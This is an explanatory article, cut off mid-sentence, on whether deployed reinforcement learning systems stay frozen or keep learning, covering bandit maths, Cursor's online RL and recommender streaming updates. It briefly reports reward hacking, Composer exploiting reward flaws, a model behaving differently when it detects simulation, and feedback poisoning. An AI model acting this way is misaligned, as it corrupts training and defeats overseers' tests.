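# Frozen policies and continual online learning in deployed reinforcement learning systems

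## What does it mean for a deployed policy to be frozen or to keep learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software improves at a task by trial and error. The software acts, something measures the result, and a learning algorithm makes actions with good results more likely. Researchers have trained Go players, balloon controllers and coding assistants this way. Some of these systems stopped learning before anyone used them, while others keep learning for as long as they are in service, and users usually cannot tell which kind they are using.

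A news site might use a program to choose between two headlines for the same story. This program is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what it observes (the reader's country, the time of day) to what it does (show headline A or headline B). The *parameters*, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside that rule. The headline program could work with just one parameter, while a large language model has billions. *Reward* is a number, computed from an outcome, that a learning algorithm uses to change the policy. In this example, it could be 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not.

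The editors want readers to find the story worth their time, but that is hard to count, so they count clicks instead. Clicks are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the editors want. A headline that misdescribes the story may get many clicks from readers who don't find the story worth their time, which is a *proxy failure*. When a policy exploits its reward in this way, engineers call it *reward hacking*.

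A *frozen policy* is one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. *Online learning* means updating a policy from the outcomes of its own use while it stays in service. A single setting can determine which of the two happens. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a tiny network with 64 parameters, trained in the standard way by moving each parameter in small steps towards better results. If the step size shrinks to zero, the network settles permanently on one set of parameters; otherwise, its parameters keep changing.

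### Three tests for any deployed system

Words such as "adaptive" or "personalised" do not settle whether a product learns after release. Three questions do, taken in order.

1. Does anyone measure an outcome after release? A click, a completed ride or an accepted line of code would count.
2. Does the operator turn that outcome into a reward, a number tied to the actions that led to it? A yearly satisfaction score for the whole product is a measurement, but it gives a learning algorithm nothing in particular to reinforce.
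3. Does the reward change the policy, and how soon?

Many systems pass only the first two tests. Behdin and colleagues use the term *measurable deployment* for cases where an agent with limited capacity or resources still gets a reward signal after release, whether or not anyone uses that signal. They complain that many operators keep their policies fixed even when they have reliable feedback, such as click-through rates, revenue, or acceptance rates.

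It therefore matters whether a system learns from a reward or only logs it. Suppose a coding assistant's acceptance rate goes only to a dashboard. The operator may call that number a reward, but no algorithm uses it, so deleting the log tonight would not change how the assistant behaves tomorrow. If the assistant learned from the log, deleting it would change tomorrow's policy. Clicks that go unused in March may still become training data in June, which is why the third question is how soon.

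### The range of arrangements

Some of the most famous reinforcement learning systems were frozen when deployed, including AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, and the learned controllers that flew stratospheric balloons and steered the plasma in tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor. Most agents built on language models are frozen too, because continual parameter updates are costly and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). *Memento-Skills* and *Learning on the Job* (2026) both keep the weights fixed and add an external memory, where the agent stores lessons from past tasks and looks them up later.

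Cursor, which makes a code editor, is near the continual-learning end of the range. It turns users' responses into reward and puts a new *checkpoint* (a saved version of the model's parameters) into service within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes this process for Cursor's code-completion model, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes it for the company's coding agent.

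| Arrangement | What happens to a measured outcome | When it changes behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing, or the operator logs it | Never, unless someone replaces the policy | AlphaGo, balloon and tokamak controllers (Behdin and colleagues) |
| Frozen with memory | The agent writes a lesson to an external store | The next time the agent retrieves that lesson; the weights never change | *Learning on the Job*, *Memento-Skills* |
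| Periodic retraining | The operator stores it as data for the next version | At the next release, often weeks or months later | Many ride-hailing systems that match drivers to riders (Behdin and colleagues) |
| New checkpoints within hours | A pipeline turns it into reward and updates the weights | After 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor Tab, about five for Composer | Jain; Jackson and colleagues |
| Continuous updates | The system revises its estimates as outcomes arrive | Almost at once | Lyft's driver matching, from 2021 (Behdin and colleagues) |

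One way to measure this range is to count the different policies used to collect data during learning, as *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) does. Training on one fixed dataset counts as a single deployment, while ordinary online algorithms need hundreds to millions. By the same count, a model retrained monthly goes through 12 versions a year, and one retrained every two hours goes through about 4,400.

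The measure counts deployments because each policy should be validated before it goes out, so the count roughly reflects how much testing is needed. The method proposed with it learned to control simulated robots from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, collecting 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience each time. A few large updates can evidently replace many small ones, at least on benchmarks where the simulated world, unlike readers or road traffic, stays the same between deployments.

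Whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing notebook (the second row of the table) is still learning depends on how its behaviours are defined. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) proves that any agent can be described as switching between members of some set of base behaviours, and that infinitely many such sets will work. Relative to a chosen set, an agent has stopped learning once it acts like one member of the set forever after. If the set counts the weights and the notebook procedure as a single behaviour, whatever the notebook contains, the agent stopped learning when it was released. If the set counts the weights with each particular notebook as a separate behaviour, the agent keeps learning for as long as new notes change what it does. Engineers who call a model frozen mean that its weights are fixed, so its behaviour may still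 change.

### Two headlines

Suppose headline A draws 5 clicks per 100 views and headline B draws 4. The site tries both, picks A and freezes the choice. Later, events make B more topical, and it would now draw 7. The frozen policy keeps showing A, so the site misses 2 clicks in every 100 views. The dashboard doesn't reveal the loss, because A's rate hasn't changed and nobody sees B any more.

The only way to find out is to show B to somebody. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not look best at present in order to learn their outcomes. Let a second chooser always give 5% of views to whichever headline it currently rates lower. Its clicks per 100 views run as follows:

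- Before the change: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.95, which is 0.05 worse than the frozen chooser.
- After B rises, while the learner still favours A: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 7 = 5.10.
- Once it has switched to B: 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.90.

The learner loses 0.05 before B improves and gains 1.90 afterwards, 38 times as much. Leaving the lag aside, exploration is worthwhile if B's good spell gets more than one thirty-eighth as many views as the period before it. If B never improves, the frozen chooser does better by 0.05. Exploration is also easier to justify here because a wrong headline does little harm, whereas trying the second-best option on 5% of braking decisions would be too dangerous.

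How quickly the learner switches headlines depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose it has already shown B 100,000 times and rates each headline by its average over all views so far. B's average then needs another 50,000 views at the new rate to climb from 4 to 5, which takes a million views of the story if B is shown in 5% of them. Suppose instead that each view moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between the estimate and the latest outcome, say one part in 5,000. Older clicks then count for less over time, and on average B's estimate passes 5 after about 2,000 views of B. However, the estimate keeps fluctuating even when nothing is changing, and with a much larger fraction the learner would switch headlines by chance.

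### The policy gradient, and why it calls for fresh data

The headline chooser can keep a tally for each option. A language model cannot, since it has far too many possible outputs, so its trainers adjust the parameters directly. The usual tool is the policy gradient, which Jain states for actions that earn their reward in one step:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s,θ) ]

The symbols are these.

- s is the situation the system faces, and a is the action it takes.
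- θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together.
- π(a|s,θ) is the probability that the policy, with those parameters, takes action a in situation s.
- R(s,a) is the reward that follows.
- J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list with one slope per parameter, each giving how fast a quantity rises as that parameter rises.
- E is an average over the situations that turn up and the actions that *this* policy takes in them.

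The formula comes from differentiating the average reward, which in a given situation is the sum over all actions of π(a|s,θ) times R(s,a). The gradient is the sum of ∇π times R over the actions, and ∇π equals π times ∇ log π. Every term therefore contains a factor of π, which makes the gradient an average of R times ∇ log π, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. An engineer can estimate it by letting the policy act, recording the rewards and averaging R times ∇ log π over the actions taken. Because the weights come from the current policy, this estimate requires *on-policy data*, records of actions chosen by the same version of the policy that is being updated.

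The headline example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose the chooser has a single parameter θ that raises the probability of A along the standard S-shaped curve, and θ is set so that A gets 95% of views. Then ∇ log π is 0.05 for a view of A and −0.95 for a view of B. In 100 views, at the original click rates, A gets 95 views and 4.75 clicks, and B gets 5 views and 0.2 clicks. The gradient estimate is 4.75 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.95 = +0.0475, which is positive, so the update correctly favours A.

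Now suppose the same policy is updated on an old log from a time when each headline got half the views. In this log, A has 2.5 clicks and B has 2. The sum becomes 2.5 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.95, or −1.775, so the update moves the policy strongly towards B, the worse headline. Each click on B carries a large weight because the current policy rarely shows B, but the old log has many of these clicks because B was shown half the time.

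The gradient formula also depends on exploration. If A gets every view, the log holds no views of B, ∇ log π for A is zero, and the gradient is therefore zero, however good B has become. Before the change, each update moves the policy slightly closer to giving A every view, so the second chooser's fixed 5% share sets a minimum level of exploration.

Stale data can be corrected by *importance sampling*, which multiplies each record by the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. Jain's statement that the estimate works only if the actions come from the policy being optimised is therefore slightly too strong. In the headline log, the weights are 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for A and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for B, which restore the sum to exactly +0.0475.

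The correction is much more fragile for a language model, because an answer is a long string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the new version makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 145. A few such answers can outweigh the rest of the batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each record. It equals the number of records when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single record dominates. The 100 reweighted headline views have an effective sample size of about 55.

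In one run, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using answers generated by a version of the model ten updates old. They capped the largest importance weights, a common precaution that makes training more stable but the estimate less accurate. The effective sample size still shrank and then collapsed, and accuracy dropped abruptly with it. They then shrank the update whenever the effective sample size fell and subtracted a better-chosen baseline from the reward. With these changes, training stayed stable on data up to 128 updates old, which shows that data can be on-policy to different degrees. The experiments used benchmark tasks and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about learning from live users' feedback.

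Only the current version of a policy can produce on-policy data, so a company that uses policy gradients to train on user interactions has to deploy each new version before it can properly compute the next update. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for Composer's short cycle, which takes about five hours and keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy.

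## Do deployed language-model agents receive reward?

Most deployed language-model agents do not receive reward. Developers use reward to train a language model, then fix its weights and release it. Clicking thumbs-up under an answer does not change the model that produced it. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that telling the model it did a good job does not change its weights either. An assistant that seems to remember a user is a frozen model with an external memory of earlier chats.

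Cursor is the main exception to this pattern, and several research groups published ways to imitate it in 2026.

### Reward before release

Even Cursor's coding agent gets most of its training in the ordinary way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes continued pretraining, which improves the model's knowledge of code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

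Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, described the second phase in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The trainers run the agent through an entire simulated coding session, which might take 50 turns, and then score the result. The score may come from another language model or from a check such as whether the code compiles. Each training step takes 5 to 15 minutes and produces a new version of the weights. For most models, these steps stop before release, and nothing the agent then does for a customer changes the released weights.

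### How a rating can reach the next model

A rating can still influence a later model. The operator logs the conversation, picks out the useful cases, turns them into training examples, trains the next version on them, tests it and releases it. This is periodic retraining, with a delay of months. Jain wrote in 2025 that most language-model providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model only every few months.

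Much of the conversation data is discarded before training. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. WildFeedback, a dataset derived from it, kept only about 3% of the collection, selecting conversations in which the user's next message expressed dissatisfaction or asked for a correction. It turned these into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request. Trainers can use such pairs much as they use paid labellers' judgements.

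It is hard to establish from outside how much large providers train on user interactions. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Those ratings shaped a later version of the model, not the one that users had rated. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) states that providers typically discard the information in user conversations, which is too strong for at least OpenAI.

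### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Developers and researchers give several reasons for freezing, and some hold up much better than others.

In ordinary use, a deployed language model rarely receives a numerical reward, as Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. It usually receives text, such as an error message or a complaint, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms cannot use directly. But some products do produce a numerical signal, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, and newer methods can learn from the text itself.

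The quality of the feedback text is a harder problem to solve. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) used a language model to check whether users' first feedback on a task was relevant, diagnosed the fault, and was specific and actionable. Simulated users' feedback met all these criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with only 50.4% for real users. The real feedback came from a curated dataset, so feedback in raw logs is probably worse.

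Another obstacle is that the model runs on the company's servers, while the files, tools and customers the agent deals with are on the user's side. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, compares the scores of several attempts at the same task, but nobody can reset a customer's working day to try again. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers only algorithms that learn from one attempt per situation. The policy gradient can work this way, so the obstacle rules out only some algorithms. Whether the company can see the outcome matters more. Cursor makes the editor and can record what happens to the code, but a company that sells its model to other firms through an API may never learn what happened to the output.

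The resources needed to update a model have become a weaker reason to keep it frozen, at least when everyone shares one model. A full snapshot of the weights in the Composer 2 run took about a terabyte, and the trainers had to send new ones to computing clusters around the world. Dzhulgakov says that only some of the weights change at each step, so sending just the changes can cut the transfer about twentyfold and finish it within minutes. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) takes even fewer resources. It trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares the size of an adapter to that of a short phone video. Training still needs hardware. Fallah and colleagues used two graphics processors for a small model, one to serve it and one to keep training it.

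Privacy is a reason for caution whether a policy is frozen or continually updated, because logs can also be used to train the next frozen release. In *Echo*, an account of learning from programmers' edits at Tencent Cloud, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous anonymisation of live sessions. Their pipeline also filters out passwords and personal details that programmers leave in their code. Updating a model every few hours gives people less time to check that such filters worked. Deleting a log entry is also much easier than removing its effect from weights already trained on it.

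The best reason to freeze a deployed model's weights is the need to test it. A company can spend weeks testing a fixed model, and the results will describe the model that customers use. If the weights change every few hours, the results go out of date just as fast. Learning from users also lets them influence the training data. According to Transformer, bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues concede that their method cannot by itself distinguish a benign correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

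Automated tests can keep up with a short release cycle in a narrow product such as a coding agent. The makers of the most capable general models have been moving towards longer waits. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help develop later ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The 14-day rule applies to internal research, not to customers, but a five-hour release cycle would go through 67 checkpoints in that time.

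### Cursor Tab: choosing when to suggest nothing

Tab, the code-completion model in Cursor's editor, receives reward from its users. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit, and the programmer can accept a displayed suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to Jain, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

Wrong suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants it to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Jain's illustration assigns a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to silence. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

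0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when no suggestion is shown, then showing a suggestion with probability p of acceptance has an average reward of p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance averages 0.15 and one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the policy with the highest average reward shows the first and withholds the second. The same method works for any threshold t. With a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection, the average reward is p − t.

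Maximising this reward is different from maximising the accept rate. A model that suggested only closing brackets could have a very high accept rate, but it would miss an expected reward of 0.15 each time it withheld a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

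GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion, as Parth Thakkar found in 2022. A small statistical model combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead trained its Tab model both to write suggestions and to determine whether to show them.

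Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint, so it can fit in 12 to 16 rounds of learning a day. With 400 million requests a day, each round covers 25 to 33 million requests, though many of them produce no visible suggestion for users to accept or reject. Like the headline chooser, Tab needs to explore, because users can't respond to suggestions they haven't seen. Its outputs are partly random, so it occasionally shows a doubtful suggestion.

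Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both models faced the same requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. In that case, almost all of the reduction came from suggestions users would have rejected, which was the reward's purpose. These are the company's own figures, and Jain gives neither the old accept rate nor the sample size. The two models may also have differed in more than their exposure to live feedback.

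### Composer: from a user's response to a new checkpoint

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so a single keypress can't show whether it did well. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues explain that these sessions reproduce the computer quite well but not the person giving the instructions. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and then behaves differently. Training on live use avoids both problems.

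The cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 runs as follows.

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor's data pipeline gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into reward.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the weights and applies the update.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software engineering tasks.
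5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor puts the checkpoint into service, and users' responses to it become the next batch of data.

The five-hour cycle needs large batches because users' responses are a noisy measure of an edit's quality. It also depends on quick feedback, which usually arrives within an hour of the suggested edit because most interactions are short. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unattended for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, since users would be judging finished work.

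Cursor evaluated the method with A/B tests, which serve different versions of a product to different users at the same time. The tests covered Composer 1.5 served through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison with last month's product because both groups use the product under the same conditions. But the quality gains are small, and the figures also come from Cursor, which published them without sample sizes, error margins or baselines. Cursor also didn't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Whether an edit stays in the code is an imperfect measure of its quality, since busy programmers keep code they haven't read closely.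 Composer learned to exploit flaws in its reward during this training, and Cursor had to correct those flaws.

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs this loop, which was last clearly confirmed in March 2026. In May 2026 Cursor released a successor model, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to harder simulated environments, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and a new way of training on written hints. It does not mention updates from live use. This omission is weak evidence that the practice ended, because the announcement covers how Cursor built the model, and the live loop operates on a model already in service.

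### Five methods for learning from use

Few companies have Cursor's combination of an editor, a simple measure of whether users accept suggestions, and hundreds of millions of requests a day. Five research projects from 2026 try to get a learning signal from more ordinary data.

| Method | What it learns from | Where its authors tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from user turns (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The user's next message | Logged conversations and simulated users | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% |
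| SLIFT, or selective self-learning (Li and colleagues) | Selected parts of that message | Simulated and logged feedback | Average score on MemoryBench rose from 49.2 to 55.9 |
| Online Experiential Learning (Dong, Ye and colleagues) | Lessons the model writes after reading text feedback | Two small grid games | Pass rate on one game rose from 7.3% to 31.1% |
| CLaaS (Fallah and colleagues) | An automatic checker's verdict | 100 scenarios with a simulated attacker | Success rate rose from 27.2% to 75.2% |
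| Echo (Dong, Liang and colleagues) | The code the user finally kept | Tencent's CodeBuddy, in live use | Acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% |

#### Self-distillation from the user's next message

A language model often gives a better answer once it has read the user's complaint about the first one. Self-distillation turns that improvement into training data. The training system computes how likely the model was to write each token of its original answer, first without the complaint and then with it, and adjusts the weights to bring the first set of probabilities closer to the second. For each token yᵢ, Kleine Buening and colleagues compute

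Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer and o is the user's next message. Aᵢ replaces R in the policy gradient.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects that one word was enough. If the objection lowers the probability of the first unnecessary token from 0.6 to 0.1, that token's Aᵢ is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "yes". If the user instead asks an unrelated arithmetic question, the token's probability barely changes, so Aᵢ is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

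Although nobody has scored the answer, Aᵢ is a reward in the sense used here, because it is a number that comes from an outcome and changes the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, training on Aᵢ amounts to maximising what the user wanted but never stated as a number. This largely answers the objection that ordinary conversation contains no reward.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations improved modestly on all five reported tests, usually by one to three percentage points. When trained instead on a random, unfiltered sample of WildChat of the same size, the model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and its mathematics and coding scores fell slightly. None of these models was deployed while it learned. The data was also off-policy, because the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

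A separate experiment updated a model after each exchange with a simulated user. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked concise, casual answers, the updated model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the comparisons, so the result shows fast adaptation to that simulator but is weaker evidence about adaptation to people.

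#### Deciding which feedback should change the model

Li and colleagues object that one message can contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and then request a poem about something else. Training on the whole message could teach the model to use kitchen analogies everywhere.

The SLIFT method has the model split each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original task. "Fix" marks something every valid answer needed, such as the correct fact. "Spec" marks an optional refinement, such as the analogy, and "Null" marks material that gives no reliable direction for improving the original answer, such as the poem. Fix parts train one adapter, which changes the default behaviour. Spec parts train a second adapter, which takes the finished answer as input and either leaves it alone or proposes a change.

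An 8-billion-parameter model classified the parts of real users' feedback as Fix (19.4%), Spec (42.9%) or Null (37.7%). Only the parts classed as Fix should change the answering model's default behaviour, so by this classification about four-fifths of what users say after an answer should not change it.

Sorting the feedback helped in the tests. On MemoryBench, where simulated users give the feedback, unsorted self-distillation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 49.2 to 49.6, while SLIFT raised it to 55.9. For a 14-billion-parameter model, unsorted feedback slightly hurt performance and SLIFT gained 3.4 points. Training on real users' feedback produced much smaller gains on held-out requests from the same source, about one percentage point for the larger model. This is consistent with the gap in usable feedback that Li and colleagues measured, and it suggests discounting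 any result that rests on simulated users.

#### Lessons from games, and an agent under attack

In Online Experiential Learning, a method from Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, the model plays a game without knowing the rules, reads the text that the game returns after each move and writes down general lessons. These lessons help when they are in the model's context, but the benefit levels off as they fill it up. The model is then trained to respond without the lessons in the same way as a copy of itself that can see them, which builds the lessons into its weights. This training uses saved positions from earlier games, so the server never needs to run the game. The improved model then returns to the user's side and plays again, producing material for the next round of training.

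Writing the lessons was essential. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on the lessons raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on raw game transcripts gave 7.8%. On Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, a small model did better with lessons from its own games (31.1%) than with lessons from a larger model's games (22.7%). These experiments address the lack of both reward and server access, but in a highly controlled setting. The Frozen Lake grid had nine squares, every move produced an accurate description of its result, and each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games.

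CLaaS (continual learning as a service) is closer to a system a company could install. An agent sends its requests to an ordinary chat interface, and the system saves each attempt in a buffer, trains an adapter on samples from the buffer and loads the new adapter into the running model. Fallah and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model that had to follow its operator's rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker's tactics changed as the agent improved, so one round of training before release could not have covered them all.

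The 75.2% in the table includes scenarios the model had already trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, the average was 61.2%, more than double the starting rate. Placing earlier examples in the model's context without changing any weights brought no gain, and the final rate was 24.1%.

Reusing old attempts made training more efficient, up to a limit. With a standard policy gradient method, performance improved as attempts stayed in the buffer longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50 because the data was too stale. With self-distillation, training remained stable at 50. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype, and it has not yet been shown to work without a reliable checker, which the benchmark supplied and most deployed agents lack.

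#### Echo: learning from the code that users keep

Echo is the only one of the five with results from a live product, CodeBuddy. At the time of the study, CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made about 273 completion requests a day. Together they made about 2.7 million requests a day, less than 1% of Tab's volume.

Echo uses no reward in this product. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the system records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The system treats whatever is there at that point as the correct completion, whether the programmer accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion. A second language model trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples. The trainers then fine-tune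 the completion model to produce the remaining code directly.

A rejected suggestion therefore gives Echo more information than it gives Tab. Tab gets a reward of −0.25 and no indication of what the programmer wanted, whereas Echo gets the code the programmer wrote instead. But programmers also leave quick hacks in their files, and Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Echo may learn these as correct.

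The acceptance rate rose by ten percentage points over five months. A model can raise that rate by suggesting less, but the AI-generated share of users' code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so suggesting less cannot fully explain the increase. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained on static data.

These results support training on users' corrections but are weaker evidence for continual learning. Dong, Liang and colleagues attribute the five-month rise to step-by-step improvements in how they extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the data, and their main training set stayed at 50,000 examples. A company could get much of this benefit by periodically retraining a frozen model on such data.

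### Announcements up to December 2026

Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of early December, no large laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose shared weights keep changing in response to its users.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a large model and updates the module's weights during use, while the main model stays frozen. Surprising input triggers these updates, so the module learns what to expect without any measure of whether the user was satisfied.

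A university preprint from November 2026 describes a model that edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model had no users and worked from graded practice problems. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve every model that such a process produces.

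## How do advertising and recommendation systems learn while they run?

Advertising and recommendation systems get plenty of the feedback that language-model agents lack. The largest make billions of predictions a day, and users' clicks and purchases soon show how accurate those predictions were. Operators have used these outcomes to update running systems since at least 2013. Many of these systems, however, use clicks to correct their predictions rather than as rewards, and a fixed rule then uses the predictions to choose what to show.

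### From one impression to new parameters

An *impression* is one showing of one item to one person. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to learn from impressions as they come in. A recommended cooking video would pass through it as follows.

1. A server scores the candidate videos with its current parameters and shows the user those with the best scores. The system logs the *features*, which are the facts the model used (the user's ID, the video's ID, the time of day), under a key unique to that request.
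2. The user clicks, likes the video or scrolls past. The system logs any action under the same key.
3. A program known as the joiner matches the two logs and writes a training example, which consists of the features and a *label*: 1 for a click, 0 for none. Actions arrive late and out of order, so the joiner keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk.
4. A training machine compares the label with the model's prediction and adjusts a training copy of the parameters.
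5. At intervals, the training copy sends its changed parameters to the servers that answer users' requests.

The joiner has to use the features as they stood when the server ranked the video. If it looked up the user's viewing history an hour later, that history might include the click the model is supposed to predict. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes a way to rebuild the history exactly as it was, without storing a full copy for every impression. The paper also describes how production models learn directly from a stream of examples, while hourly copies of the same stream go into tables for experiments and for preparing new models.

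Sending out the new parameters is difficult because a production model is several terabytes in size. Most of that is *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or other feature. Only a small share of the embeddings change in any minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes, so ByteDance sends the changed ones every minute or so. The parameters that all users share change more slowly, so ByteDance sends them once a day, when traffic is low. The model in service therefore combines embeddings a few minutes old with shared parameters up to a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this.

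Liu and colleagues tested different intervals between model updates on a public dataset of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo, training on five days of data and simulating live updates over the next two. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. A model without updates scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. They conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes raised AUC by only 0.02 percentage points.

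In their live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training improved AUC by much more, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. They don't say how old the comparison model was, so the figure is hard to interpret.

More recent systems have the same structure but shorter delays. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the usual sequence as batch training on stored data, then streaming training on new interactions, and its own data stream adds a delay of only minutes. *Memory Layer* (2026) cut the delay between the training machine and the live servers from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. Very large models can take longer to update. According to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), copying a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than four hours, and sending only the changes can still take more than 14 minutes.

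### Why a missing click is ambiguous

A click determines the label immediately. The absence of a click might mean that the user wasn't interested, hasn't decided yet, or has clicked but the click hasn't been logged yet. The operator has to choose how long the system waits before recording a 0. If the wait is too short, some of the zeros are wrong, and *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls these *fake negatives*. If it is too long, the model learns from old behaviour.

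A system usually has to wait only a short time to learn whether a user clicked an ad. Advertisers often care more about *conversions*, such as purchases or sign-ups, which can come weeks after the click. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measures the effect of this delay on a log of about 16 million ad clicks from Criteo. Labels recorded 12 hours after the click held less than half of the information about who would eventually convert (0.24 of about 0.53 nats, a unit of information), while labels recorded after 30 days held nearly all of it.

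An operator who wants both fresh data and correct labels has to estimate how many conversions are still to come. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, do this for Kwai, a video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Their system records a label one hour after each click, although its target is conversion within 30 days. The two are related by

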